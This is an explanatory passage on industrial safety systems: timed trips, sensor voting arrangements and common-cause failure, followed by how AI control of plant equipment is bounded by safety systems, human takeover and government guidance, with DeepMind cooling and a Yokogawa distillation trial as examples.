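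A safety system can also wait briefly before it trips. The steam line described in PTQ normally runs at 230°C. In the fault the engineers studied, the steam reaches 280°C after 44 seconds, which starts a five-minute timer. This gives routine control a chance to increase the cooling spray. If the steam is still too hot when the timer runs out, the safety system shuts off the line. It has 72 seconds to do this before the pipe wall reaches its limit. A second trip, set at a higher temperature, acts at once in case the spray fails completely and waiting would not help.

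### Letting sensors vote

A safety system can often check a doubtful reading against other sensors in a fraction of a second. Engineers describe these systems by how many sensors must detect a problem before the system trips. Either sensor can cause a trip in a "one out of two" (1oo2) system, while a "two out of three" (2oo3) system needs at least two. ABB's *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018) explains that a 1oo2 system still works if one sensor fails, and a "two out of four" system still works after two failures.

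Suppose that at any moment each sensor has a 1% chance of falsely reporting danger and a 1% chance of missing real danger, independently of the other sensors.

| Arrangement | Chance of a needless trip | Chance of missing real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| One out of two | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Two out of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, the designer must choose between fewer needless trips and fewer missed dangers. Adding a third sensor and requiring any two to agree (2oo3) reduces both, so this arrangement is popular where needless trips are expensive.

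The benefit depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose one failure in 20 affects all three at once, for example because they share a pipe that gets blocked. The chance of missing real danger then rises from 0.03% to about 0.08%, and most of that risk comes from shared failures. A fourth sensor on the same pipe would not do much to prevent them.

Voting can also discard useful information when sensor readings differ for a reason. The Toledo fuel gas drum had one level instrument that measured the weight of the liquid, on the assumption that it was mostly water, and another that used radar to find the surface. During the 2019 overflow, the first showed about 65% and the second 100%. Both may have been working correctly, because naphtha is lighter than water. Since the fatal fire, the refinery has had an alarm that sounds when the two readings differ by more than 10%, to warn operators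 that the drum probably contains something flammable.

### Where AI fits

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published voluntary guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, led the work with its Australian counterpart. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the agencies advise operators of critical infrastructure to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They also conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

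The agencies' reasons are that language models can produce plausible but false information, other AI models can become less accurate as a plant changes, and engineers may find it hard to explain a model's decision or certify it as safe. Better language models would weaken the first objection, but the system would still need to respond within a guaranteed time, which the guidance warns AI systems may fail to do.

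Adding a person doesn't solve the timing problem either. The agencies cite delay as one reason to keep a human in the loop, but they also warn that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before operators notice. Human approval works well for decisions that can wait, such as those in the guidance's fictional example of a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It is too slow to protect the overheating reactor, where the operator has four minutes, so the independent safety system has to limit what the AI can do there.

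The guidance therefore also says that companies should set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people, and that staff should keep practising manual operation so that they can take over. CISA also recommends comparing an AI system's false alarms with how often real faults occur. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 pumps a day, one of which is about to fail. If it catches 95% of failing pumps and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones, about ten of its 11 daily warnings will be false. Those false warnings could make work harder for operators at a busy control desk.

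Google's data centres were an early example of AI moving from advice to control. In 2016, DeepMind's software recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators decided whether to use them. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In 2018, the company described a new version that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, it collected data from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose those that would use the least energy while meeting its safety constraints.

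DeepMind's engineers stopped requiring approval for each decision and instead limited what the AI could do. The software discarded actions it was unsure about, and the local control system checked the rest before carrying them out. Operators could take over at any time, with conventional rules as a fallback. The engineers also kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for reliability. DeepMind reported average energy savings of around 30%. In later experiments on two commercial cooling systems, published in 2022, its researchers reported savings of 9% and 13%.

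A chemical plant is a harder test than data centre cooling, where temperatures change slowly enough that there is usually time to correct a mistake. In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, control a distillation column for 35 days. It had learned on a simulator, so its early mistakes did no physical damage. Workers had previously adjusted the column's valves by hand because conventional automation couldn't handle the task. The plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, adopted the system permanently in 2023, and the companies reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control.

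These results come from companies that developed or used the systems, and they mainly concern efficiency in normal operation. They are good evidence that AI can make frequent adjustments without human approval when conventional controls limit its choices and can take over. They don't show that AI could replace a safety system, because such a system may be needed only once in ten years, and 35 successful days provide almost no evidence about faults that rare.
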